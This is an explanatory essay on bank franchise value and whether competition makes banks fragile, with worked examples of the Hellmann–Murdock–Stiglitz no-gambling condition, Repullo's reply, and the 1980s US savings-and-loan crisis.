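# Franchise value and the debate over whether competition makes banks fragile

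## How banks earn, borrow and fail

A bank's franchise value is the present value of the excess profits it expects to earn if it stays in business. Economists also call it charter value, after the licence that allows a bank to operate. When a bank fails, its owners lose those future profits along with the money they invested, so the owners of a bank with a valuable franchise have a reason to avoid risks that could make it fail. Competition tends to shrink these profits, but banking economists disagree about whether this makes banks more likely to fail. The disagreement starts from how a bank makes money and who bears its losses.

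### A balance sheet of 100

A bank that has lent out 100 might have raised 92 of it from depositors and 8 from its owners. The 8 is the bank's capital, which is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. It is not a reserve of cash in a vault, because the bank has lent it out with the rest.

Suppose a bank lends 100 at 8%, using 92 from depositors and 8 from its owners. Depositors receive 5% a year, and the owners could also earn 5% elsewhere. The bank's margin, the gap between what it earns on loans and what it pays for funds, is 3 points. It collects 8 in interest, pays depositors 4.6 and keeps 3.4, assuming that customers' fees exactly cover the staff and branches. The owners could have earned 0.4 of that by investing elsewhere. The other 3 is rent, which means profit above what it takes to keep capital and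 labour in their present use. If rivals force the bank to lend at 6%, the margin falls to 1 point and the rent to 1.

| | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Interest from borrowers | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Interest to depositors | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Yearly profit | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary return on the owners' 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rent | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Loan loss that uses up the year's profit and the capital | 11.4 | 9.4 |

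If borrowers fail to repay 8 of the 100, the remaining loans are worth 92, exactly what the bank owes its depositors, and the capital is gone. Any further loss makes the bank insolvent. The year's profit lets the bank absorb slightly larger losses, as the last row of the table shows, provided that borrowers pay the interest on the bad loans before defaulting. Even so, the bank can survive losing only about a tenth of its assets, a small margin by the standards of most industries.

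Real American banks hold somewhat more capital than this. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) puts the industry's equity at 10.28% of assets at the end of 2025. According to the FDIC's *Statistics At A Glance*, the net interest margin was 3.30% that year and stayed between 2.54% and 3.76% from 2005 to 2025. It was 3.32% in the second quarter of 2026 (FDIC, 2026). The 3-point bank is therefore close to the average, and the 1-point bank is a hypothetical case of much fiercer competition than the industry as a whole has seen in two decades. Profits are lower than in the example, at 1.20% of assets in 2025, because real banks have running costs that fees do not cover and some loans go bad every year.

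Banks wrote off 2.55% of their loans in 2010 and 0.62% in 2025, after subtracting what they recovered on earlier bad loans. The yearly rates from 2008 to 2011 add up to about 7.9%, almost exactly the capital of the bank in the example, although real banks also had four years of income to absorb the losses. In those four years 414 insured institutions failed, compared with three in the previous three years.

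Strictly speaking, a bank fails when its regulator closes it. That can happen long after the bank's capital is gone, or before, if depositors withdraw money faster than the bank can sell its loans.

### Limited liability, deposit insurance and moral hazard

The owners of a bank have limited liability, which means they can lose no more than they put in. If the loans in the example fall in value to 80, the owners lose their 8. The depositors lose the other 12, unless their deposits are insured, in which case the insurer pays.

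For most of the FDIC's history, the premium for this protection did not depend on a bank's risk. Congress required a flat rate from 1934 until 1991, starting at 8.3 basis points (0.083%) of domestic deposits, according to Money and Banking's *Thoughts on Deposit Insurance*. At that rate, a bank with deposits of 92 would have paid less than 0.08 a year, whether it lent to the town's safest households or its riskiest property developer.

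Leaving interest aside, the bank can hold either safe loans that will still be worth 100 in a year or risky loans that are equally likely to be worth 120 or 80. Both are worth 100 on average, but the risky loans are better for the owners. With the safe loans, the owners keep 8 after paying the depositors. With the risky loans, they keep 28 if things go well and nothing if they go badly, an average of 14. Their expected gain of 6 comes entirely from the insurer, which pays 12 in the bad case, or 6 on average, and collects the same small premium either way.

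This is moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Limited liability alone would produce it less reliably, because depositors who stood to lose 12 would demand a higher interest rate from a bank that made risky loans, or take their money elsewhere, and the owners would pay for the gamble. Insurance removes the depositors' reason to do either. A premium that rose with risk would put the cost back on the owners, but a flat one does not. The FDIC likewise says that creditors who do not suffer the full consequences of a failure are less likely to monitor the bank.

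In *Banks with Something to Lose*, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, imagine a "FirstRisk Bank" with little capital and few prospects that lends to a high-tech start-up. The bank's owners make a large profit if the start-up repays, and lose very little if it defaults and the bank fails. Choosing riskier assets because the bank's creditors or their insurer bear the losses is called bank risk-shifting.

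In 1993 the United States replaced the flat rate with premiums that differ by risk group. Shoukry points out in *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* that higher charges for risk can reduce moral hazard. They can do so only to the extent that the insurer can tell in advance which banks are risky. Supervisors also inspect banks and set minimum capital ratios. If the owners in the example had put in 20 of capital instead of 8, the risky loans would have cost the insurer nothing, and the owners would have received no subsidy.

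### What franchise value is, and what it is not

The prospect of losing its charter if it becomes insolvent also restrains a bank, and this restraint does not depend on the regulator. In *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, Marcus (1984) objected that the usual account of banks exploiting flat-rate insurance left out this loss. He found that when the charter is included, a bank's best policy can be either extreme caution or extreme risk.

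The definition that Demsetz and colleagues use has two parts that are easy to overlook. Franchise value counts only profits beyond all costs, including the cost of capital, so the ordinary return on the owners' money is not in it. And it counts them only for a bank that continues to operate. In the example, the rent is 3 a year. A payment of 3 a year from now is worth 3/1.05, or 2.86, today at a discount rate of 5%; the payment ten years out is worth 1.84. If the rent continues for ever, the whole series adds up to

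3/1.05 + 3/1.05² + 3/1.05³ + … = 3/0.05 = 60.

At a margin of 1 point, with a rent of 1, the same sum gives 20.

A franchise value of 60 is far too large for a typical bank of this size. American banks earned 11.82% on their equity in 2025. If shareholders require 10%, the rent is less than 2 points on equity, or roughly 0.2 for every 100 of assets, which is worth about 2 when discounted at 10%. If shareholders require 12%, there is no rent. This crude calculation shows how much any estimate of franchise value depends on the return shareholders require, which nobody observes directly.

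Current profit is a poor guide to franchise value. Suppose the bank in the example learns that the government will open its market to any competitor in ten years, and that the rent will then disappear. This year's profit is still 3.4, but the franchise value drops from 60 to about 23.

Limits on entry are the oldest source of banks' rents. American law long kept banks from expanding across state lines and, in many states, from opening branches freely, which protected local lenders from one another. Entry remains rare. The FDIC counted 178 new commercial banks in 2006 and four in 2025, although banks can be slow to enter because the business looks unattractive as well as because entry is restricted.

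Customer relationships are another source of franchise value. A bank that has dealt with a firm for years knows things about its creditworthiness that other lenders do not. This knowledge makes lending cheaper, and the borrower may find it hard to switch banks. Some banks are also better run than others, and Demsetz and colleagues note that such banks may have gained from deregulation by growing at the expense of weaker rivals. More competition can therefore lower the average franchise value without lowering every bank's.

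Another part of a bank's franchise value, called the deposit franchise, comes from paying depositors less than market interest rates. People accept the lower rate because money in the bank is safe and they can spend it at any time. *The deposit franchise value of euro area banks* (Pancaro, Passantino and Pietsch, 2025) ties this advantage partly to high barriers to entry, since only banks may take deposits. The deposit franchise lasts only as long as the depositors stay.

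Franchise value is not capital, although a bank's owners stand to lose both. As the San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024) explains, franchise value, unlike capital, does not appear in the accounts and regulators do not count it, though it should show up in the bank's share price. If the bank in the example loses 10 on its loans, it has 90 with which to repay 92, however good its prospects. Those prospects may persuade investors to put in new money, but investors would have to believe in them just after the bank has lost money.

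The value of the government's guarantee is harder to separate from franchise value, and some studies don't separate the two. *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares* (Thomson, 1987) lists five sources of charter value for thrifts, the American savings and loan associations that specialised in home mortgages. Three resemble the sources above: business relationships, expertise in a particular market and rents from laws that restrict competition. The other two are subsidised loans from a federal agency and the federal deposit guarantee.

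Counting the deposit guarantee together with the other sources of franchise value obscures the argument, because the guarantee is worth more to the owners when the bank takes more risk. Suppose an insolvent bank has loans worth 80 and deposits of 92. If the loans are equally likely to end the year at 100 or at 60, the owners will have 8 or nothing, so their shares are worth about 4 even though the bank's capital is minus 12. If the possible outcomes are instead 120 and 40, the shares are worth about 14. Thomson found a real case in Beverly Hills Savings and Loan in California. At the end of March 1985, the stock market valued it at $19.21 million, although its book equity was minus $58.091 million. The regulator closed it about a month later.

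This confusion also makes franchise value hard to measure. Thomson estimated that charter value, including the guarantee, made up between 10% and 35% of the stock-market value of 43 thrifts in 1984–86, but in half of the quarters he could not statistically distinguish it from zero. He concluded that changes in the value of the guarantee dominated the pattern. Any study that infers franchise value from share prices has the same problem, including those that use Tobin's q (the market value of a firm's assets divided by their book value).

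### Why a failed bank's franchise does not sell for its full value

The threat of losing the franchise restrains a bank's owners only if they cannot sell it intact on the day the bank fails. In practice, much of it is gone by then. The FDIC usually looks for another bank to take over the assets and deposits together, and a buyer will often pay a premium for the business. Demsetz and colleagues doubt that such a sale preserves the full value where lending relationships are longstanding. The old bank's knowledge of its borrowers does not transfer as easily as its loan files. Deposits can also leave. In *Deposit Franchise Runs* (Drechsler, Savov and colleagues, 2024), a bank loses the value of its low-interest deposits when depositors withdraw.

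Most of the franchise value that survives a bank's failure does not go to its owners. Thomson cites earlier work in which the FDIC uses the purchase premium to reduce its costs of disposing of the bank. The San Francisco Fed goes further and calls the franchise worthless after a failure. That is about right for shareholders who receive nothing, but probably too strong for the economy as a whole, since the buyer has paid for something.

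Shareholders sometimes receive something when a bank fails. When the FDIC rescued Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, in 1984, the original stockholders got the right to buy shares in the reorganised bank. Thomson values that right at about $155 million, close to a fifth of the new bank's estimated equity. Owners who expect such treatment have less to fear from failure, whatever their franchise is worth.

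### The two views

According to the competition-fragility view, more competition makes banks more likely to fail. Gan (2004) describes a mechanism in which banks that compete harder bid up deposit rates, which reduces their franchise value. Their owners then have less to lose and take more risk.

The competition-stability view holds that more competition makes banks less likely to fail. On this view, competition lowers the interest that borrowers pay, which makes them less inclined to choose risky projects and so less likely to default.

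## Why future profits can restrain risk today

The competition-fragility view rests on a chain of claims:

1. Competition lowers banks' margins.
2. Lower margins reduce franchise value.
3. A bank that fails forfeits its franchise value.
4. A bank can choose how much risk to take without its depositors, their insurer or its supervisor seeing the choice.
5. A bank with less franchise value therefore takes more risk.

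In an early statement of the argument, Marcus (1984) concluded that as a bank's charter loses value, taking risk is more likely to be the best policy for its owners. Deregulation in the United States was then reducing the value of existing charters by making it easier to enter banking, and he warned that more banks could become insolvent unless other policies offset this. Arping's *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?* (2014) summarises Marcus as arguing that poorly capitalised banks try to weaken their balance sheets to get the most out of deposit insurance, while well-capitalised banks strengthen theirs to protect their charters.

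### The no-gambling condition

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, turned the argument into a model in which banks compete for deposits year after year. Each bank offers a deposit rate, collects deposits and chooses between two assets. The prudent asset returns α per unit invested with certainty. The gamble returns a higher amount, γ, with probability θ. If the gamble fails, it returns too little to repay the depositors, and the regulator closes the bank. On average, the gamble returns less than the prudent asset.

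In the lecture notes *Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000)*, Bizzotto (2016) derives the simplest version of the model, in which the bank has no capital. Deposits cost the bank r per unit, and the discount factor δ is the value to the owners today of 1 received next year.

A prudent bank earns α − r a year on each unit of deposits. A gambling bank expects to earn θ(γ − r), because its owners receive nothing if the gamble fails. The difference between the two is what the owners gain this year by gambling. What they put at risk is every later year's profit, which is worth δ(α − r)/(1 − δ) today if the bank stays prudent, and they lose it with probability 1 − θ. The bank therefore stays prudent if

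θ(γ − r) − (α − r) ≤ (1 − θ)δ(α − r)/(1 − δ).

This is the no-gambling condition. The following example uses made-up numbers that are not from the paper. The prudent asset returns 1.06. The gamble returns 1.10 nine times out of ten and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 1.04. δ is 0.95. The table gives the results for a bank with deposits of 100.

| | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 1.8 points | Margin of 1.5 points |
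|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit rate | 3.0% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Yearly profit if prudent | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| Expected profit this year from gambling | 6.30 | 5.22 | 4.95 |
| Gain this year from gambling | 3.30 | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Value today of later prudent profits | 57.0 | 34.2 | 28.5 |
| Expected loss of those profits | 5.70 | 3.42 | 2.85 |
| The owners' choice | Prudent | Indifferent | Gamble |

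The gain from gambling is nearly the same in every column. Gambling becomes the better choice because the owners have less to lose when the margin falls from 3 points to 1.5, which halves the value of later profits. The bank switches to gambling at a margin of 1.8 points, or a deposit rate of 4.2%.

The condition leaves out the 0.5 that a failed gamble returns, because the owners get nothing whether the loans are then worth 50 or 5. The amount does matter to the insurer, which would have to pay about 54 for every 100 of deposits if the loans were worth 50.

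The result depends on how much the owners value future profits. If δ is 0.90 instead of 0.95, a bank needs a margin of 3.6 points to stay prudent, so the bank earning 3 points gambles. A manager who expects to leave in a few years might discount the bank's distant profits even more heavily.

### What a capital requirement adds and takes away

Capital requirements are the standard way to restrain risk-taking, because they give a bank's owners more to lose when a gamble fails. Hellmann and colleagues accept this but add that capital is costly, so requiring more of it reduces the bank's profits in every later year and therefore its franchise value.

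Suppose the regulator requires capital of k per unit of deposits, and that each unit of capital costs the owners ρ, which is more than the prudent asset returns. The highest deposit rate at which the bank stays prudent becomes

r̂ = (1 − δ)(1 + k)(α − θγ)/(1 − θ) + δ[α(1 + k) − ρk].

With no capital, this gives the 4.2% of the example. More capital raises the first term, because the owners bear more of the loss from a gamble. Hellmann and colleagues call this the capital-at-risk effect. More capital also lowers the second term, because the bank must pay ρ for money on which it earns only α. They call this the franchise-value effect. In the example, a requirement of 8% of deposits has these results:

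| | Capital costs 7% | Capital costs 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest prudent deposit rate without capital | 4.20% | 4.20% |
| Capital-at-risk effect | +0.28 points | +0.28 points |
| Franchise-value effect | −0.08 points | −0.30 points |
| Highest prudent deposit rate with capital of 8% | 4.40% | 4.18% |

At any given deposit rate, the requirement makes the bank more willing to be prudent if capital costs 7% and slightly less willing if it costs 10%. At about 9.7%, the requirement has no net effect.

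Hellmann and colleagues prove that the franchise-value effect dominates only when owners are far-sighted enough. An owner who demands 10% on capital would normally discount future profits at about 10%, which implies a δ close to 0.90. At that value, the capital requirement raises the highest prudent deposit rate from 2.40% to 2.67%, even though capital still costs 10%. The perverse result in the example therefore arises only if owners discount the future at about 5% but pay 10% for capital. This is possible if the capital comes from new shareholders, and Hellmann and colleagues suggest treating ρ as the cost to existing owners of diluting their stake.

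Two arguments support treating capital as costly. The first is that if capital cost nothing, regulators would simply require enough of it to stop banks from gambling, and banks would comply. The second is that a binding requirement increases banks' demand for equity funding, which raises the return investors require. The first argument is weaker than it looks, since banks could also resist capital because it shrinks their subsidy from the deposit insurer. Losing that subsidy is a cost to the banks' owners but a saving to the insurer.

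### The temptation to bid for deposits

The no-gambling condition takes the bank's deposits as given. When a bank can attract more by raising its rate, prudence is harder to sustain.

Suppose every bank in the example, again without capital, pays 4.2%, the highest rate consistent with prudence. One bank considers paying 4.4%, which would raise its deposits from 100 to 110. If it stayed prudent, its profit would fall from 1.80 to 1.76, because it would earn only 1.6 points on the 110. But if it gambled, the higher rate would raise its expected profit this year from 5.22 to about 5.54, while its expected loss of franchise value would be 3.42 at either rate. The bank was indifferent between prudence and gambling at 4.2%, so it now prefers to raise its rate and gamble.

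A bank that gambles expects to earn more this year on each extra deposit than a prudent bank does, so it has more reason to bid for deposits. Hellmann and colleagues call this the market-stealing effect. A capital requirement just high enough to keep a bank prudent with its existing deposits is therefore too low once the bank can attract others. The regulator must raise the requirement until the cost of backing each new deposit with capital discourages banks from bidding so hard.

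Capital requirements thus work partly by pushing down deposit rates, and Hellmann and colleagues ask why a regulator should not limit those rates directly. In their basic model, some combination of a deposit-rate ceiling and a lower capital requirement is always better than a capital requirement alone, because it keeps banks prudent and pays depositors the same interest while banks spend less on capital. They no longer claim that this is always true once they let the returns on loans and bank shares vary, because a lower capital requirement can then reduce lending and leave borrowers worse off.

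In *Franchise Value and the Dynamics of Financial Liberalization* (1999), Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz describe franchise value as a form of intangible capital. A ceiling on deposit rates creates it by giving banks cheap deposits for as long as they stay solvent, provided the owners believe the government will keep the ceiling in place. A ceiling also makes it more attractive to open new banks, which could compete the profits away. To deal with this, their 2000 paper proposes charging new banks a licence fee where entry would otherwise be too cheap.

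Ceilings on deposit interest have drawbacks. Banks that cannot compete on interest open unnecessary branches, advertise and give away toasters, which uses up part of the profit that the ceiling was meant to protect. Savers can also move their money to money-market funds. When inflation rises, a fixed ceiling can leave savers earning less than the rate of inflation, as happened in the United States after the oil shock of 1973.

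One proposal is to cap deposit rates slightly above what prudent banks pay. If competition leaves prudent banks paying 4.0%, for example, a ceiling of 4.2% does not affect them, but it stops a gambling bank from outbidding them by much. The proposal sets the ceiling at a fixed premium over the yield on Treasury bills of the same maturity, so that it moves with the market. Limiting how fast banks may grow would have a similar effect, but it would also hold back banks that grow because they are better run.

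This part of the paper seems more persuasive than the general case for low deposit rates. Setting such a ceiling slightly too high or too low does limited damage, and a bank's rapid growth through unusually high deposit rates is much easier to observe than the quality of its loans.

### Repullo's reply

Whether capital requirements damage franchise value depends on who pays for the capital. Repullo's reply, *Capital Requirements, Market Power and Risk-Taking in Banking* (2004), keeps the choice between a prudent asset and a gamble but models the competition for deposits explicitly. In Repullo's 2002 draft, banks are spaced evenly around a circle, and depositors, who are also spread evenly along it, find it costly to travel. This travel cost lets a bank pay depositors less than its assets earn.

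When all the banks are prudent, they pay a deposit rate of

r = α − μ/n − (ρ − α)k,

where μ is the cost of travelling and n is the number of banks. The last term is the extra cost of capital, and it comes entirely out of the depositors' interest. The banks' profits after paying for their capital do not change, and neither does their franchise value. Only the capital-at-risk effect is left, so a higher requirement always makes gambling less attractive.

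In the earlier example, a bank that pays 4.30% and has no capital gambles, because the highest prudent rate is 4.20%. If it must hold capital of 8% that costs 10%, the highest prudent rate falls to 4.18%, so the bank still gambles if it keeps paying 4.30%. But the extra cost of the capital is 0.32 for every 100 of deposits. If all banks pass this on to depositors, the deposit rate falls to 3.98%, and the bank no longer gains by gambling with the deposits it has.

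The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Hellmann and colleagues also find that capital requirements lower deposit rates, and that a high enough requirement makes banks prudent. Their perverse effect arises when the deposit rate is held fixed, whereas Repullo's result depends on the rate adjusting fully. Full adjustment is a strong assumption. Depositors in the 2002 draft can only put their money in a bank, so banks can cut rates together without losing deposits. Where savers can easily move to money-market funds, banks would probably have to bear part of the cost of the capital requirement, and some of the franchise-value effect would return.

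Repullo finds that either a uniform capital requirement or a binding ceiling on deposit rates can make it possible for banks to invest prudently when margins are small, but both reduce what depositors earn. Capital requirements that are higher for riskier assets, and ceilings that prudent banks do not reach, avoid this reduction. Of these two policies, only the risk-based requirements always work. However, they depend on which asset a bank has chosen, and the model assumes that the regulator cannot see this. In the 2002 draft, Repullo suggests that regulators could induce banks to reveal their risks by letting them calculate their own requirements. That gives a gambling bank a reason to understate its risk, and Repullo notes that the regulator would have to evaluate the banks' systems.

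The draft also finds that at some margins, banks may end up either all prudent or all gambling. If every other bank gambles and pays high deposit rates, a prudent bank must offer lower rates and loses deposits, so it may do better by gambling too. A bank's caution can therefore depend on its competitors' behavior as well as its own margin.

### How well the premises hold

In these models, competition lowers margins almost by construction, because more competition means that depositors switch banks more readily. A prudent bank raises its deposit rate until the extra interest on its existing deposits uses up the profit on the new ones. If a rise of 0.1 points brings in about 3.3% more deposits, the bank stops at a margin of 3 points. If the same rise brings in about 6.7% more, it stops at 1.5 points.

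It is harder to tell in practice whether deregulation has reduced franchise value. *Sources of Bank Charter Value* (Furlong and Kwan, 2006) reports that American banks' charter values rose substantially from the early 1990s, after declining for decades. Competition changed in this period, but so did banks' efficiency and range of business, and the economy was doing well.

Lower margins almost automatically reduce a bank's franchise value if its size and costs stay the same. Because franchise value falls as soon as owners learn of future competition, Hellmann and colleagues argue that announcing liberalisation can itself make banks less prudent. Suppose the bank that earns 3 points in the worked example learns that its margin will fall to 1 point from next year. Its expected loss from a failed gamble is now less than 3, even counting what it could earn by gambling later, while the gain is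 still 3.30. So it gambles this year, before its margin falls. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that regulators should tighten their rules before loosening them, for example by first lowering the deposit-rate ceiling that they intend to remove.

In the model, owners lose the whole franchise value if their bank fails, because the regulator inspects every bank at the end of each year and immediately closes any that cannot repay its depositors. Real regulators have often been slower, as Beverly Hills Savings and Loan shows, and shareholders sometimes keep something after a rescue. If the owners in the example expected to keep half of the franchise value after a failed gamble, the bank would need a margin of about 3.4 points to stay prudent, instead of 1.8.

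Supervisors need franchise value to discourage gambling because they cannot see every risk in time to forbid it. *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking* (Matutes and Vives, 2000) compares banks whose risk depositors can observe with banks whose risk they cannot. When depositors can observe risk and have no insurance, controlling deposit rates or volumes is enough to get the best available outcome. When risk is hidden, the regulator may also need to restrict what banks can invest in. Even when depositors can see the risk, intense competition leads banks to offer excessively high deposit rates if a failure imposes large costs on the rest of society.

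The list of premises omits deposit insurance, although the model assumes it. Hellmann and colleagues claim that all their qualitative results hold without it, and they give the proof in a 1998 working paper. The claim makes sense up to a point, because once depositors have accepted a rate in the belief that a bank will be prudent, its owners still gain if they secretly gamble and win.

But uninsured depositors may anticipate the gamble. If those in the example did and wanted an average return of 4%, the bank would have to promise them 10%, which would leave its owners nothing even when the gamble succeeded. Matutes and Vives find that flat-rate insurance tends to make banks bid more aggressively for deposits when competition is intense, while premiums that reflect risk lead to lower deposit rates and fewer failures than no insurance. So the incentive to gamble can exist without insurance,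 but the type of insurance affects how strong it is. *How Capital Buffers Vary Across Countries*, an empirical study, likewise concludes that better accounting disclosure and less generous insurance make charter value more effective at restraining risk.

Lower franchise value leads to more risk, and in the model the change is abrupt. The bank in the example is equally prudent at margins of 3 points and 2 points, then switches completely to the riskier choice at 1.8. Franchise value could therefore fall a long way without any visible effect, and then a small further fall could increase risk sharply.

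The switch is abrupt because the bank has only two assets to choose from. A more serious problem is that the prudent asset never loses money, so a prudent bank cannot fail however thin its margin. Real loans do lose money, and a bank with a thin margin has less income to cover the losses. Arping allows for this by letting the return on a bank's loans vary continuously with the economy and how carefully the bank monitors them.

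In Arping's model, more competition for deposits can either increase or reduce a bank's risk-taking. Higher deposit rates leave the owners with less of the benefit from monitoring loans carefully, and lower future profits give them less reason to avoid failure. Both make the bank less careful. But higher deposit rates also bring the bank closer to failure, and it may respond by monitoring its loans more carefully to save what is left of its franchise.

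In this model, even when competition makes a bank more careful, the bank fails more often because the extra care never fully makes up for the thinner margin. Banks facing intense competition also have less reason to hold capital beyond the minimum. A regulator who saw safer loans might wrongly conclude that the banks had become safer too.

Arping's result supports the competition-fragility view that more competition leads to more bank failures, but it undermines the usual explanation that banks fail more often because they gamble. The result applies only to competition for deposits. Competition can also lower loan rates, which can change the risks borrowers take, but all of these models leave out that effect.

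## Deregulation and the savings-and-loan crisis

The United States abolished its ceilings on deposit rates shortly before hundreds of thrifts failed in the 1980s, a sequence Hellmann and colleagues cite in support of their argument. But many thrifts were already insolvent by the time the ceilings were gone, and Congress and the regulators loosened several other rules in the same few years.

### High interest rates and the first insolvencies

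Thrifts took in savings that depositors could withdraw at short notice and lent the money for decades at fixed rates. Regulation Q, a Federal Reserve rule from the 1930s, capped the interest that banks could pay, and thrifts had similar ceilings. The ceilings held down thrifts' costs as long as savers couldn't earn more elsewhere. When market interest rates rose between 1979 and 1982, savers moved their money into money-market funds, which hold short-term securities and pay the market rate.

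Suppose a thrift has lent 100 at a fixed 8% and owes depositors 95. If it pays them 5%, it earns 3.25 a year before running costs. If it has to pay 10% to keep them, it loses 1.5 a year until borrowers repay the old mortgages. Keeping the ceiling on deposit rates would not have saved the thrift, because depositors would have left and it would have had to sell its mortgages to pay them, at a time when a $100,000 mortgage at 8% might fetch only $80,000.

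The savings-and-loan industry's net income fell from $0.8 billion in 1980 to a loss of $4.6 billion in 1981, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. From 1980 to 1982, 118 thrifts with assets of $43 billion failed. In the previous 45 years, only 143 had failed, with assets of $4.5 billion.

| Year | Net income ($ billion) | Tangible capital (% of assets) | Insolvent thrifts still open | Their assets ($ billion) |
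|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 43 | 0.4 |
| 1982 | −4.1 | 0.5 | 415 | 220.0 |
| 1984 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 695 | 360.2 |
| 1986 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 672 | 343.1 |
| 1988 | −13.4 | 1.6 | 508 | 297.3 |

### Two Acts and a decision to wait

Congress passed two laws to help the industry. The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 began to phase out the ceilings on deposit rates and raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. It also gave federally chartered thrifts more freedom to lend to developers for land purchases and construction. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 widened thrifts' investment powers further and removed the limit on how much they could lend against a property, so a thrift could finance a development's entire appraised value.

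The higher limit on deposit insurance and deregulated interest rates were meant to bring savers back from money-market funds. They also made it easy for a thrift to grow. Because the savers were insured, brokers could gather deposits from across the country and place them in bundles with whichever thrift offered the highest rate.

Some states went further than Congress. After many of California's largest thrifts switched to federal charters, the state passed a law that, from January 1983, let the remaining state-chartered thrifts invest in property without limit. The FDIC describes a "competition in laxity" in which states loosened their rules to keep the thrifts they supervised and the fees those thrifts paid.

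The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts, let insolvent ones stay open, partly because their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), lacked the money to cover their closure. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, and the FSLIC had $6.3 billion. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell.

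The Board therefore made thrifts look healthier. It cut the minimum net worth from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and 3% in January 1982, and let thrifts spread losses on the sale of old mortgages over ten years. It also encouraged healthy thrifts to take over insolvent ones. A buyer that acquired mortgages worth $80 and deposits of $100 could record the $20 difference as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up 67% of the industry's reported capital.

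Waiting worked for some thrifts, as interest rates dropped sharply in 1983 and many traditional lenders returned to profit. But insolvent thrifts still held 35% of the industry's assets and were free to grow. Between 1982 and 1985, total thrift assets rose by 56%, more than twice the rate at banks. Home mortgages fell from 78% of thrifts' assets in 1981 to 56% in 1986 as thrifts moved into other business, of which loans to developers did the most damage. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years and failed in March 1984.

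### What the crisis cost

A total of 1,043 thrifts, with assets of $519 billion, failed between 1986 and 1995. Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the thrift industry $29.1 billion. The FDIC gives a slightly higher figure, $160.1 billion, from a government audit published in 1996. The difference is probably due to the audit's earlier date, since the estimated cost fell every year after 1991 as a stronger economy raised the value of the failed thrifts' assets.

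Hellmann and colleagues mention losses of $180 billion, or 3.2% of GDP, without a breakdown, so any explanation of why their figure exceeds Curry and Shibut's has to be tentative. Starting the count in 1980 would not close the gap, because the failures of 1980 to 1985 cost about $12 billion by the FDIC's yearly figures, which would raise Curry and Shibut's total only to roughly $165 billion.

The $180 billion figure more likely comes from an older forecast. In June 1991, officials expected the thrifts that had failed since the start of 1989 to cost between $100 billion and $160 billion. Adding the $63 billion for earlier failures gives a range that includes $180 billion. The direct cost of the later group turned out to be $82.7 billion.

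Some published estimates of the crisis's cost reached $500 billion. Including interest on the money borrowed for the clean-up can double or triple an estimate, but Curry and Shibut reject this as double counting. Someone who buys a $100,000 house with a 30-year mortgage at 10% pays more than $300,000 over the life of the loan, but the price of the house is still $100,000.

### Five explanations

The thrift losses of 1981 and 1982 came from ordinary home loans made years earlier, under the protection of the ceilings on deposit rates. They do not fit the view that lost franchise value was the main cause of the crisis. If it was, the thrifts that faced the most competition should have taken the most risk, even when they were still solvent. *Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, Bank Regulation* counts the government's encouragement of long fixed-rate mortgages financed with short-term deposits as a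 major cause. Higher interest rates and money-market funds were also destroying the value of the ceilings before Congress removed them. Lost franchise value could still help explain how thrifts behaved after these losses.

Insolvency gives a thrift's owners a different motive for taking risks, because they have already lost their capital and can recover it only through a large enough gain. On this account, the thrifts that were most insolvent in 1982 should have gambled most, and closing them would have prevented much of the later loss, however competitive the market. The model of Hellmann and colleagues has no such "zombie" banks because it assumes that regulators close insolvent banks promptly. Insolvent thrifts held more than a third of the industry's assets at the end of 1984, so the model leaves out a large part of the crisis it is meant to help explain.

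Insolvent thrifts also drove up deposit rates for their healthy competitors. In Texas they bid so hard for deposits that even well-capitalised banks and thrifts had to pay an estimated 0.5 percentage points or more above the usual rate. The FDIC reports that the difference shrank once regulators had begun to deal with the worst thrifts, and by the end of 1989 Texas banks paid only 0.08 points more than banks elsewhere. The thrifts' bidding was much like the market-stealing effect in Hellmann and colleagues' model, in which a gambling bank outbids prudent ones. But in Texas the gambling partly caused the thin margins, so it is risky to infer from thin margins alone that competition caused the gambling.

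Where laws gave thrifts wide powers and inspections were rare, even thrifts with good margins should have taken more risk. Florida, California and Texas had some of the most liberal laws, and their supervision was soft. In 1984 the average thrift examiner earned $24,775, compared with $30,764 to $37,900 at the three federal banking agencies, and the industry regularly hired away experienced examiners. Nearly 500 new thrifts opened between 1980 and 1986. Their founders and the buyers of existing thrifts included dentists who had never run a financial institution and property developers who stood to benefit from easy loans.

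Mutual savings banks suffered from the same mismatch between old mortgages and new deposit rates as the thrifts, but the FDIC insured many of them, and it had the money to close failing ones and the will to restrain others. Some later failed because of bad investments, but the FDIC says the cost "pales in comparison" with that of the thrifts. The FDIC is judging its own record against that of an agency whose work it took over. Still, the comparison suggests that interest rates alone need not have caused losses nearly as large as those of the thrift crisis.

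Even without any gambling, regional property busts would have caused losses concentrated in a few places, including at careful lenders and commercial banks. Thrift losses were in fact concentrated, with unprofitable Texas thrifts accounting for 62% of the national total in 1987, and Texas banks suffered too. But thrifts and banks had financed the overbuilding that preceded the bust, so it was not simply bad luck.

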